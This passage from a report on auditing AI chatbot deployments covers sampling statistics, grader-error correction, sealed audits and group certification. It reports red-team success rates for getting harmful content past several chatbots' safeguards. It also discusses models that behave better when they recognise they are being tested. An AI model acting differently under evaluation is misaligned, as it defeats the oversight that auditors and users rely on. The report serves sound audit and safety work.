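| ChatGPT, developer interface | 37 of 60 | 62% |
| ChatGPT, public app | 23 of 60 | 38% |
| Claude, public app | 4 of 60 | 7% |
| Meta AI, public app | 3 of 60 | 5% |
| Claude, developer interface | 1 of 60 | 2% |
| All seven | 145 of 420 | 35% |

The pooled 35% poorly describes nearly every system in the table. It also depends on which systems the researchers included, since the four public apps average 29% and the three developer interfaces 42%. A regulator who heard only the pooled figure might demand moderate improvements from everyone, when two products needed a great deal of work and the other two needed little.

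Small deployers build on the developer interfaces, where the rates ranged from 2% to 62%. An auditor whose population uses several models should therefore report a separate rate for each. The rates apply to a persistent user who knows how to get around a refusal, and are much higher than an ordinary pharmacy customer would encounter.

An auditor who tracks only the overall success rate can also miss changes over time. During the audit, Google released a new version of the Gemini model, and the researchers repeated the developer-interface test. The overall rate rose only from 58% to 62%. But in small samples, successful attempts to obtain self-harm material fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12, while successful attempts to obtain help with bullying children rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6.

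Repeating the same test often gave a different verdict. The researchers made up to three attempts at each combination of system, language and harmful output, and the results differed in 27% of combinations. The share was 50% for Gemini and 5% for Claude's developer interface. Some of this variation comes from the attacking model, which wrote new messages every time. A product that fails half the time has a one in eight chance of passing three attempts in a row, so a single pass is weak evidence.

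The audit also shows how hard it is for an outsider to explain a difference in results. ChatGPT's public app did better than its developer interface, but the researchers could not tell whether the app's extra filters or its model made the difference, because the app mostly ran a smaller model than the one they had tested through the developer interface. They also reached the developer interfaces through a reseller, which may have routed some requests to a different host.

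### Correcting a rate for grading mistakes

The correction for grading mistakes comes from medical screening, where doctors have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs two facts about the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty products that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound products that it passes. The observed failure rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

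observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the grader fails 10% of products, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 5.9%. Among 10,000 products, the numbers look like this:

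| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 529 | 59 | 588 |
| Sound | 471 | 8,941 | 9,412 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Almost half of the flagged products are sound, so publishing the list of names would wrongly accuse 471 deployers. Publishing the uncorrected 10% rate would overstate the problem by 70%.

The correction works badly for rare faults. Suppose the same grader could test all 10,000 deployers in the running example, and the 40 dangerous ones did give worse answers. It would flag 36 of the 40, plus 498 of the 9,960 others, for an observed rate of 5.3%. The formula corrects this to 0.4%, but only if the auditor uses the grader's exact specificity, 0.95. If the auditor assumed 0.96, the estimate would be 1.6%, about four times too high. At 0.94, the estimate would be negative, which is impossible and which the auditor would usually report as zero.

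The auditor also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human verdicts. If people judge 100 products acceptable and the grader wrongly flags five of them, the specificity is probably between 0.89 and 0.98. With an observed fault rate of 10%, that uncertainty alone means the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 9.5%. With 1,000 acceptable products and 50 false alarms, the range for the true rate would narrow to roughly 4% to 7%. When faults are rare, reviewers' time is often better spent on acceptable products than on faulty ones, because false alarms cause most of the distortion in the estimate.

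The human verdicts should cover the same kind of product as the one being tested. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that specialists would need to check their grader before anyone used it on medical, financial or legal chatbots. A grader can also learn the wrong signs of safety. Steel and colleagues found that 49 self-harm conversations included a crisis hotline or similar help, and in three of those the chatbot supplied the harmful content anyway. A grader that treats such referrals as a sign of safety might pass a pharmacy chatbot that gives the wrong dose and then recommends asking a pharmacist.

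If the auditor wants to identify the dangerous deployments as well as estimate how common they are, people should read every flagged conversation before anyone contacts a deployer. In the running example, they would read 534 conversations, a manageable number, and find 36 dangerous deployments, but they would miss the four that the grader passed.

### What an outsider cannot reach

Outside testing covers only products that the tester can open. This excludes internal tools such as a company's system for sorting job applications, a lender's credit assistant or a clinic's triage system, which are among the highest-stakes uses. If 15 of the 40 dangerous deployments were internal tools, even a perfect test of every public chatbot would miss them, and the resulting rate would apply only to public products. Products behind a customer login are somewhat easier to test because the auditor may be able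 to open an account, though a bank will not usually give one to an invented person.

Faults that appear only in rare conversations are hard to find even in public products. Suppose a pharmacy's leaflet search returns an outdated page for one medicine, and one conversation in 200 is about that medicine. An auditor who asked five ordinary questions would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing the fault, and would need to ask roughly 600 for a 95% chance. The auditor could find it immediately by asking about that medicine, but would have to suspect the fault already.

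A test from a fresh account also differs from real use. Steel and colleagues note that public chatbots often remember earlier conversations, so a vulnerable user who has returned for weeks may get different answers than a newcomer would. They used fresh accounts to isolate the safety measures, so they did not test the effects of memory. An auditor can build up a history before testing, but this takes longer and covers only the histories the auditor thinks to invent.

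Testers cannot detect some safeguards from the product's answers, such as a pharmacist reading doubtful conversations the next morning or the pharmacy's system checking a reservation before accepting it. Testing these safeguards could also cause harm, since a pretend customer might reserve medicine that a real patient needs. The auditor should arrange these tests with the deployer and keep the others unannounced.

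### Products that recognise a test

An outside test is fair only if the product treats the tester like any other user. A deployer could recognise the auditor's network address and apply stricter filters to it. The model could also respond differently without anyone intending it, because test questions tend to be tidier and more pointed than real ones. deVadoss cites experiments in which language models behaved differently when they inferred that they were being evaluated, and he calculates how this could affect an audit.

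He keeps his rule that a product passes a 5% limit if it fails at most 11 of 400 cases, and assumes that a product fails 60% less often on test cases it recognises. A product with a true failure rate of 6% therefore fails 2.4% of the cases it recognises. It would have about ten failures if it recognised all 400 cases, compared with 24 if it recognised none. The table gives the probability that a product over the limit passes.

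| True failure rate | Recognises no tests | Recognises half | Recognises all | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.743 | 0.002 |
| 8% | Below 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.371 | Below 0.001 |
| 10% | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | 0.122 | Below 0.001 |

In the sealed audit, the test cases are real conversations, and nobody outside the audit knows which ones count until the conversations are over. For a pharmacy platform, the auditor might draw 400 random numbers between 1 and 20,000, add a long random string to the list, and publish a cryptographic hash of it, which fixes the numbers without revealing them. The platform then handles its next 20,000 conversations as usual. Afterwards the auditor publishes the list, anyone can check it against the hash, and independent reviewers grade the 400 conversations with those numbers.

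The sealed sample contains real customers' questions, so the chatbot has no test to recognise, and its failure rate in the sample is, on average, its real failure rate. The auditor can also use the sample to check the outside test. If the chatbot failed 2% of the auditor's own questions about medicines but 6% of similar questions in the sample, the auditor should suspect that the chatbot recognised the test, or that the test questions were easier than those of real customers.

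deVadoss attaches two conditions to the sealed audit. The reviewers must be independent, because a deployer that controls the marking can corrupt the result, and their work must not be visible to the system while it is still answering. The auditor should add a third and have the platform store all 20,000 conversations before the list comes out, or the deployer could edit the 400 that matter. Customers would have to know that reviewers may read their conversations, and a small pharmacy might take months to accumulate enough of them.

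Real traffic also contains few of the questions an auditor cares about most. If one customer in a hundred asks about a child's dose, the 400 sealed conversations will include about four such questions, whereas a written test can include 400. An auditor who can do both would use written questions to look for specific faults and a sealed sample to measure how often customers encounter them.

The 0.743 depends on the assumption that recognition cuts failures by 60%, which deVadoss did not measure on any real product. His calculation also leaves out grading mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged 5% of acceptable answers would find about 20 failures in 400 conversations with a perfect chatbot. With a limit of 11 failures, that chatbot would pass less than 2.5% of the time, however well the auditor had sealed the sample.

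## Drawing a random sample and stating what it proves

Outside tests cover only products open to the public, so to make a statement about all 10,000 deployers, an auditor has to inspect some of them. If the auditor chooses them at random, probability theory allows conclusions about the rest. The methods come from factory inspection, plant health and medicine, and they assume a complete list of deployers, a random draw and inspections that reach the right verdict. No published audit appears to have applied them to a population of AI deployers.

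### What the random draw adds

Suppose the auditor inspects 400 of the 10,000 deployers and finds nothing wrong. From these results alone, the dangerous share could be anywhere from 0% to 96%, because the other 9,600 could all be dangerous. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this range and applies it to checks on a model's answers. If the auditor chose the 400 at random, the upper end falls to about 0.75% at 95% confidence, because a population with a larger dangerous share would rarely produce 400 clean inspections.

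The auditor numbers the list, has a computer pick 400 different numbers, and inspects the deployers with those numbers. Anyone can check the draw if the auditor finalizes the list and the software before taking the random generator's starting number from a public source, such as a lottery result.

The auditor must not replace a deployer that refuses with one that agrees. If 40 of the 400 sampled deployers refuse and none of the other 360 is found to be dangerous, the upper confidence bound on the rate of dangerous deployers is 0.83%, but only if those that refused are no more likely to be dangerous than the rest. If all 40 were dangerous, the rate in the sample would be 10%. The report should give both figures.

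NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, tells inspectors of imported plants that sampling can show, with a known degree of confidence, that infestation is below a stated level, but can never prove that a pest is absent.

### How many inspections it takes to find one faulty deployer

If a share p of deployers is faulty, one random inspection misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n inspections all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for n gives

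n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a fault that affects 5% of deployers, n is 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. For a 1% fault it needs 299. Halving the fault rate roughly doubles the sample.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same calculation. It proposes that auditors question staff at AI companies to find out whether they understand the work that AI did for them. If 5% of projects would fail, 14 audits have a 50% chance of finding a failure, 45 have a 90% chance and 90 have a 99% chance. These figures assume random selection and independent failures. The paper suggests that auditors rely on warning signs when failures are rarer.

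The formula treats the population as endless. In a population of 10,000, every clean inspection removes one deployer from the list, so the faulty ones make up a larger share of those that remain. If D of the N deployers are faulty, the probability that n inspections miss them all is close to (1 − n/N)^D, which gives

n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D)).

With 10 faulty deployers among 10,000, this is 10,000 × (1 − 0.741), or about 2,600.

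| Faulty deployers among 10,000 | Endless-population formula | Exact number for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 59 | 59 |
| 100 (1%) | 299 | 294 |
| 40 (0.4%) | 748 | 721 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,995 | 2,588 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 29,956 | 9,500 |

The two methods agree when the sample is a small part of the population. With a budget of 400 inspections, the auditor can expect to find faults that affect about 1% of deployers, but would need 721 to be as confident of finding at least one of the 40 dangerous deployments.

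Plant inspectors choose between these formulas in the same way. The International Plant Protection Convention's standard *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) has separate calculations for small lots, large lots and pests that cluster together. The calculation for clustered pests would apply to an auditor who picks a few platforms and then inspects several customers of each, because those customers may share a fault.

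All of these numbers assume that an inspector recognises every faulty deployer. IPPC's *A Practical Manual of Methodologies for Sampling of Consignments* likewise sets the efficacy of detection at 100%. If inspectors caught only 80% of faulty deployers, the auditor would need 373 inspections instead of 299 to find a fault present in 1% of deployers. The auditor can estimate the real detection rate by having a second inspector repeat some inspections without seeing the first verdict, though both inspectors may miss the same fault.

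### What a clean sample still allows

The same formula gives the upper confidence bound after n inspections that find nothing:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 400 randomly chosen deployments all pass inspection, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share that are dangerous is 0.746%, or about 75 of 10,000. If more than 75 were dangerous, a random 400 would come up clean less than 5% of the time. Allowing for the finite population lowers the bound to 73. The probability that the true number is below the bound also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

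The rule of three puts this bound at about 3 ÷ n, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3. For 400 inspections, that is 0.75%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations without a given complication. After 50 such operations, the risk could still be as high as 6%. An auditor who reports "no dangerous deployments found" without the bound leaves readers to assume that there are none.

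Some analysts instead estimate the failure rate after n clean inspections as 1 ÷ (n + 1), as if the next inspection would find the first failure. For 400 clean inspections that is 0.25%, or 25 deployments. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, calculates that this figure is an upper bound with only about 63% confidence. It would be too low in the running example, where 40 deployments fail.

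### What 400 random inspections would find

On average, a random sample of 400 contains 400 × 40 ÷ 10,000 = 1.6 of the 40 dangerous deployments, so about 38 keep running unnoticed. The sample contains at least one about 80% of the time.

When the sample does contain failures, the auditor can calculate an exact upper bound with a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After k failures in n inspections, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

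Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i deployers out of n. A spreadsheet solves it with BETAINV(0.95, k + 1, n − k), as Scholz explains. The table shows what the auditor could end up reporting about the same population, depending only on the luck of the draw.

| Dangerous deployments found in 400 | Probability | Estimate for all 10,000 | Upper bound for all 10,000 |
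|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0 | 75 |
| 1 | 33% | 25 | 118 |
| 2 | 27% | 50 | 157 |
| 3 | 14% | 75 | 193 |
| 4 or more | 7% | 100 or more | 227 or more |

The true number, 40, is below the bound in every row, but the estimates range from zero to more than double that. Two honest auditors could easily report 0 and 75 in the same month, and neither result would show that anything had changed. To estimate a rate of 0.4% to within 0.1 percentage points, an auditor would have to inspect about 6,000 of the 10,000 deployers.

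The usual "plus or minus" margin doesn't work with so few failures. One failure in 400 would give 0.25% plus or minus 0.49 points, a range that includes impossible negative rates. *Confidence intervals*, part of an engineering handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends an exact method when failures or samples are few. In its example, four defective items out of 20 give a 90% interval from 7.1% to 40.1%, which is not centred on the observed 20%.

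### Choosing deployers, then conversations

An inspection usually involves a second sample, of conversations, because the inspector can hold only some of the possible conversations with each product. Suppose a dangerous chatbot gives a bad answer in 5% of conversations about medicines. Five test conversations would expose it 23% of the time, 20 would expose it 64% of the time, and 59 would expose it 95% of the time.

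These misses add to those from the first sample. If the auditor inspected 400 deployers and relied on conversations alone, its chance of finding at least one of the 40 dangerous deployments would be about 30% with five conversations each, 65% with 20 and 79% with 59. More conversations could not raise it above 80%, because that is the chance that the 400 deployers include a dangerous one. An inspector can see immediately from the settings page that the dose filter is off, which can replace dozens of conversations.

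An auditor who wants an average failure rate instead has to weigh the design effect, which favours more deployers, against the cost of reaching each one. Survey statisticians have a formula for the most efficient number of conversations per deployer:

m = √[(C ÷ c) × (1 − r) ÷ r],

where C is the cost of reaching one more deployer, c is the cost of holding and grading one more conversation, and r is the intraclass correlation. If reaching a deployer costs as much as 100 conversations and r is 0.3, m is about 15. If r is 0.01, m is about 100.

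The next table assumes a correlation of 0.3, a failure rate of 10% and a budget worth 40,000 conversations.

| Conversations per deployer | Deployers the budget covers | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 396 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 380 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 347 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 266 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 200 | 2.3 |

Anything from five to 50 conversations gives nearly the same precision, so a rough estimate of the correlation from the pilot is good enough.

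Grading is a large part of the cost of auditing a conversation, and handing it to a language model does not necessarily save human work, because people still have to check the grader. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model that answered exam questions with another that graded the answers. Only six pairings would have reduced the number of answers that people had to mark for the same precision, and none would have on a second set of questions, which involved images. Most graders accepted correct answers reliably, but several also accepted many wrong ones. Exam questions have one right answer, unlike advice about medicines, so an auditor should run the same comparison on its own conversations before buying automated grading.

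Very rare failures within one product need a different approach, because ordinary sampling finds severe cases only as often as they occur. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead breaks a small probability into a chain of larger ones that are multiplied together. Software grades answers by severity, keeps the questions that produced the worst ones, and generates similar questions from them, repeating this at higher levels of severity. If one question in ten passes each of four levels, the final probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and the auditor has examples of the failure after far fewer than 10,000 questions. The method requires a severity score because a plain pass or fail doesn't show which answers came closest to failure.

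### Passing or failing the whole group

Factories use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a delivery without checking every item. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* defines a plan by its sample size n and acceptance number c. The buyer accepts the delivery if the sample contains no more than c defective items and otherwise rejects it.

Under any plan, the buyer may accept a bad delivery, which in an audit of deployers would be a false certification, or reject a good one. The operating characteristic curve shows both risks by plotting the probability of acceptance against the fault rate. NIST describes choosing a plan either from published tables or by picking two points on this curve and solving for n and c.

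Suppose the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of passing a group in which 1% of deployers are dangerous. Several plans achieve this, but they differ greatly in how often they fail good groups.

| Inspections | Most dangerous deployments allowed in the sample | Chance of passing if 0.1% are dangerous | Chance of passing if 0.4% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 30% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 44% |
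| 628 | 2 | 97% | 54% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 63% |

Only the 299-inspection plan fits a budget of 400 inspections. The population in the running example has a true rate of 0.4%, less than half the limit, but would fail under this plan 70% of the time. Using all 400 inspections while still allowing no failures would lower its chance of passing from 30% to 19%.

The organisation that pays for the audit will probably ask for a looser limit. At a 2% limit, the group could pass even if 400 inspections found three dangerous deployments, and it would pass 93% of the time. The limit therefore has to be fixed before the inspections begin.

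A factory can return a rejected delivery, but a rejected group of deployers goes on serving customers. Under any plan with an acceptance number above zero, a group can pass even though the inspector has found a dangerous deployment in it. That deployment needs fixing whether or not the group passes.

### Stopping early

An auditor who inspects deployers one at a time may reach a verdict before making all the planned inspections. Under a plan that allows no failures, the first dangerous deployment decides the result. In the running example, an auditor who planned 400 inspections and stopped at that point would make about 198 on average. However, stopping early gives a poor estimate of the rate of dangerous deployments. If the first dangerous deployment were the tenth inspected, the estimate would be 10%, which is 25 times the true rate.

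Food container inspectors have a more flexible version. A United States rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, offers a single plan that samples 500 containers and accepts up to three defects, and a comparable double plan that starts with 228. Under the double plan, the inspector accepts the lot if the first 228 containers have no defects, rejects it if they have three or more, and otherwise takes a further sample. If 2% of containers were defective, the first sample would be enough to decide about 85% of the time. At 0.4%, it would be enough only 47% of the time, so early stopping saves little when the true defect rate is near the limit.

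Both designs fix the stopping rule in advance, because an auditor who changes it along the way can end up certifying a population that should fail. Suppose that 1% of deployers in a very large population are dangerous, and the auditor needs 299 clean inspections in a row to certify that the rate is below 1%. If the auditor restarts the count after each failure, it will reach 299 after about 1,900 inspections on average, and the certificate will be false.

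Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a method that stays valid even if the auditor decides during the audit what to examine next and when to stop. The auditor tries to disprove the claim that every sizeable subgroup meets a minimum pass rate, keeping a running score that works like a gambler's winnings. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues designed the method for testing cases on a single AI system, so using it on deployers is an extension.

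For example, a platform claims that at least 90% of its pharmacies pass inspection in every region. The auditor suspects that the real figure in some region is about 70%. The auditor starts with a score of 1, picks a region, and inspects a random pharmacy there. A failure multiplies the score by 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3, and a pass multiplies it by 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.78. The auditor then chooses the next region using everything it has learned so far. It rejects the claim when the score reaches 20, which would happen after three failures in a row or four failures in nine inspections.

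If exactly 90% of pharmacies pass, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 0.78 = 1, so no choice of region makes the score grow on average. The probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues note that an auditor who continuously checks an ordinary significance test is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

To pass the system, the auditor has to disprove a different claim, that its own search will find a weak subgroup within a set budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do this before the budget is spent with a probability higher than its permitted error rate, because the auditor might still find a weak subgroup later. They also show that, even after a full search, a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would be sure to find a weak subgroup, if one exists, given enough cases.

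In one experiment, researchers damaged a simulated system's answers to chemistry questions and ran each auditing method 100 times. An auditor who already knew where the fault was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases, but auditors who followed fixed plans often passed the faulty system. In another experiment, the researchers audited software that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the type of fact. The adaptive auditor did not see these types, but it learned to concentrate on the ones where the software was weak and needed fewer notes to reject it than the fixed plans did.

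Both experiments looked for weak subgroups that made up at least 5% of cases. The 40 dangerous deployments are 0.4% of the population, so the method would help only if they were concentrated in a larger group with an unusually high failure rate. Like any search, the method also doesn't estimate how common dangerous deployments are.

Other experiments also show that the savings depend on how clear the fault is. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used a similar running score to detect services that secretly send 30% of requests to a different model. The test stopped after an average of about 28 questions when the substitute was a smaller model from the same family, and about 68 when it was an unrelated model. When the only difference was a setting that controls how varied the answers are, the test detected the change within 200 questions about 1% of the time.

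In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), a sequential test for unequal treatment between groups of people needed about 200 queries on one dataset and was always right. On the same data, with a measure that could use fewer of the cases, the test made about 2,500 to 2,750 queries and was right 20% to 30% of the time, counting inconclusive results as wrong. An auditor should therefore plan for the full sample rather than count on finishing early.

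### The price of a guarantee for a small subgroup

A deployment can pass overall while failing too often in one subgroup of cases. deVadoss, who calculated the false-certification risks described earlier, also worked out what preventing this would require. In his example, the deployment fails in 2% of ordinary cases but in 15% of cases from one subgroup. For the pharmacy chatbot, that subgroup might be questions about children's doses, if they made up 1% of customers' questions. The pass rule is again at most 11 failures in 400 cases, for a 5% limit.

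| Subgroup's share of cases | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing with 400 cases | Chance of passing with 1,600 cases | Cases needed to cover the subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 0.849 | 1.000 | 31,200 |
| 5% | 2.7% | 0.628 | 0.998 | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0.330 | 0.910 | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.6% | 0.042 | 0.090 | 1,560 |

If the subgroup makes up 1% of cases, the 400-case audit certifies the deployment 85% of the time, even though the subgroup fails at three times the limit. A larger audit is more likely to certify it because the overall failure rate is below 5%, which 1,600 cases will almost always confirm.

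The 400 cases include only about four from the subgroup. At the strictness deVadoss uses, certifying the subgroup would take at least 72 cases with no failures, so four are too few even if all of them pass. He calculates that 312 subgroup cases would give an acceptable subgroup an 80% chance of certification. If the auditor draws cases at random from all traffic, it has to collect 312 ÷ 0.01 = 31,200 to get that many. If it can identify questions about children's doses in advance, it can sample them directly and needs only 312.

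deVadoss's calculations concern parts of one deployment's traffic and use invented numbers. Applying them to kinds of deployers is an extension, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 deployers are clinics. A random sample of 400 would include about four of them, far too few to say anything about clinics. If the auditor's list identifies the clinics, it can inspect 45 of them at random, and 45 clean results would show with 95% confidence that fewer than five of the 100 are dangerous.

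A similar claim about each large kind of deployer would take 59 clean inspections, so a budget of 400 inspections covers six kinds. With six statements at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 26%. Keeping that chance to 5% would raise the requirement to 94 clean inspections per kind, and the budget would then cover only four.

The auditor also has to define the groups of deployers before seeing any results, or a provider could redraw them until every group passes.

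## Certifying a group through a manager and a sample of members

Organic farming, forestry and food-safety schemes certify groups of hundreds or thousands of small producers, and the outside certifier often visits far fewer members than a random sample would need to detect a rare fault. It can do so because a group manager, such as a farmers' cooperative, is already responsible for checking the members. The manager sets rules for them, inspects them and can expel them. The certifier audits the manager and inspects some of the members again. If it is satisfied with both, it issues one certificate for the whole group.

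RSPO, the certification organisation for palm oil, defines the group manager as the person or people who manage the group and run its internal control system. That system is the set of written rules, member records and inspections the manager uses to find and correct faults.

### How an organic farming group works

Suppose a cooperative of 1,000 coffee growers wants to sell its crop in the European Union as organic.

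1. The cooperative registers every grower and field, and each grower signs a contract that lets its inspectors visit.
2. The inspectors visit every farm at least once a year and record what they find.
3. If a grower has used a banned pesticide, the cooperative stops selling that grower's coffee as organic.
4. The outside body reads the cooperative's records, inspects at least 50 of the farms itself and compares its findings with the cooperative's.
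5. The outside body grants, renews or withdraws the group's certificate.

The European Commission's minimum requirements include registration, internal inspections and the approval of new members, and all members have to work in the same country. A group also has to sell its members' products jointly, which gives the manager a second source of information. A grower who delivers twice as much coffee as the land could produce is probably buying some of it elsewhere.

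Group membership is for small farms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/848* (2018), as first adopted, let a grower join if individual certification would cost more than 2% of its organic turnover and that turnover was no more than €25,000 a year. Growers with up to five hectares also qualified, with separate limits for greenhouses and grassland. These criteria were under revision in 2026, so the current text may differ. The Fair Trade Advocacy Office (2026), a campaign group, supported the European Commission's proposed changes and welcomed amendments of 18 May that restored the 2% rule.

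A group can have at most 2,000 members. According to the EU implementing rules on EUR-Lex, a cap is needed to keep internal controls efficient and affordable. The outside body must re-inspect at least 5% of the members every year, and never fewer than ten.

When one grower breaks the rules, normally only that grower loses the right to sell as organic. The whole group loses its certificate if its internal controls are deficient enough to affect the integrity of the products, particularly if the manager failed to detect or deal with members' breaches. The manager therefore has a reason to look for breaches and act on them.

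In some schemes the manager checks only a sample of members. In 2020, FSC's *Forest Management Groups*, the Forest Stewardship Council's standard for groups of forest owners, introduced a new risk-based sampling method for the manager's own monitoring. The revision was partly meant to make certification easier for small owners. When faults are rare, however, a sample can miss most of them. If the manager of the 10,000 deployers in the running example checked 1,000 of them at random, it would find four of the 40 dangerous deployments on average.

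### The square-root rule for companies with many sites

For a single organisation with many branches, accredited certifiers follow a document from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), formerly the worldwide association of the bodies that approve certifiers. IAF (2023) sets the minimum number of sites to visit:

- at the first audit, the square root of the number of sites;
- at each yearly surveillance audit, 0.6 times the square root;
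- at recertification, normally after three years, the square root again, or 0.8 times the square root if the organisation's controls have worked well.

The certifier rounds each result up. It must pick at least a quarter of the sample at random, and it chooses the rest to cover as wide a range of sites as possible, considering complaints, earlier audit results and differences in size. It also audits the head office at least once every calendar year. If an organisation has several tiers, the rule applies to each. For a bank with four national offices, 27 regional offices and 1,700 local branches, the certifier would visit two national offices, six regional offices and 42 branches.

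The rule suits the pharmacy chain from the earlier examples quite well, requiring four visits for its twelve branches. If each branch has its own chatbot settings and three branches have the dose filter off, a random sample of four would include at least one of those three about 75% of the time.

A single serious failure has heavier consequences than in an organic group. If any site has a major nonconformity, the certifier must withhold the certificate from the whole organisation until the organisation corrects the fault. The organisation cannot avoid this by removing the failing site from its application. It must also investigate whether other sites have the same fault, and the certifier inspects more sites or inspects more often until it is satisfied.

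Certifiers may sample sites only if the sites do very similar work. They cannot sample if the standard requires them to examine local conditions that vary from site to site. Some industries, including aerospace and car manufacturing, have their own rules. When certifiers cannot sample, they visit every site at the first audit and at recertification, and 30% of the sites in each year between.

The IAF ceased operations on 1 January 2026. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a new body, now manages the international recognition arrangements, according to UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). A certifier should confirm which edition of the rules the new body applies.

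### One hundred visits to 10,000 deployers

The certifier visits 100 deployers, the square root of 10,000. If it picks them all at random, it has about a 33% chance of visiting at least one of the 40 dangerous deployments, or just under 10% if there are only ten. Only 25 of the visits have to be random, and if the certifier randomises no more than that, the chance depends mostly on how well it picks the other 75. The table compares these figures with other ways of organising the same population, assuming random selection throughout.

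| Plan for 10,000 deployers | Outside inspections | Chance of meeting at least one of 40 | Chance of meeting at least one of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random quarter of the IAF sample | 25 | 10% | 2% |
| One group under the IAF rule | 100 | 33% | 10% |
| Ten groups of 1,000 under the IAF rule | 320 | 73% | 28% |
| The auditor's full budget | 400 | 80% | 34% |
| Five groups of 2,000 under the EU organic rule | 500 | 87% | 40% |

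Over a three-year cycle the certifier would make 100 visits, then 60, then another 60. If all 220 were chosen at random and the same 40 deployments stayed dangerous throughout, the chance of visiting at least one of them would rise to about 59%.

Under the square-root rule, the share of members inspected falls as the group grows. A group of 100 needs ten visits, or 10% of its members, while a group of 10,000 needs 1%. The rule also doesn't set a fixed chance of detection. If 1% of members are dangerous, the certifier has a 10% chance of visiting at least one in a group of 100, 28% in a group of 1,000 and 64% in a group of 10,000. A manager who wants to pay for fewer inspections would merge small groups into a large one, which may be another reason for the EU's cap besides the one the EU gives.

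### Why the scheme depends on the manager's checks

If all 100 outside inspections find nothing, as many as 290 of the 10,000 deployers could still be dangerous, at 95% confidence. The certificate therefore has to rest on the organisation's management system, as the IAF document makes clear. The certifier audits and certifies that system, which must be able to work at all sites. The head office must include every site in its internal audits and have the authority to order corrections.

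A small outside sample is also a poor test of whether the manager finds dangerous members. Suppose a good manager checks all 10,000 deployers, finds 32 of the 40 dangerous ones and gets them fixed. Eight remain, and 100 random outside inspections would miss all eight about 92% of the time. If the manager checked nobody, all 40 would remain, and the same inspections would miss every one about 67% of the time. A clean result is therefore only modest evidence that the manager is good.

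The outside sample works much better against widespread sloppiness. If the manager invented one inspection record in ten, 100 random visits would include about ten members with invented records, and the certifier could ask them when the inspector came and what the inspector looked at. The certifier could also watch the manager's inspectors at work.

An auditor could measure how well the manager detects rare faults by planting some. The platform would set up 20 test accounts with the dose filter off and no real customers, without telling the people who do the checks. A manager who catches 80% of such faults would find about 16, and one who never looks would find none. Even if the manager found all 20, the miss rate for similar faults could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, but the auditor would still learn more about the manager's checks from this test than from 100 random visits. Planted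 accounts test only the checks that the manager can run on an account, so the auditor would need another kind of test to learn whether the manager notices a missing pharmacist.

### What the ISO standards for AI allow

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which cover an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) describes these requirements as building on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers.

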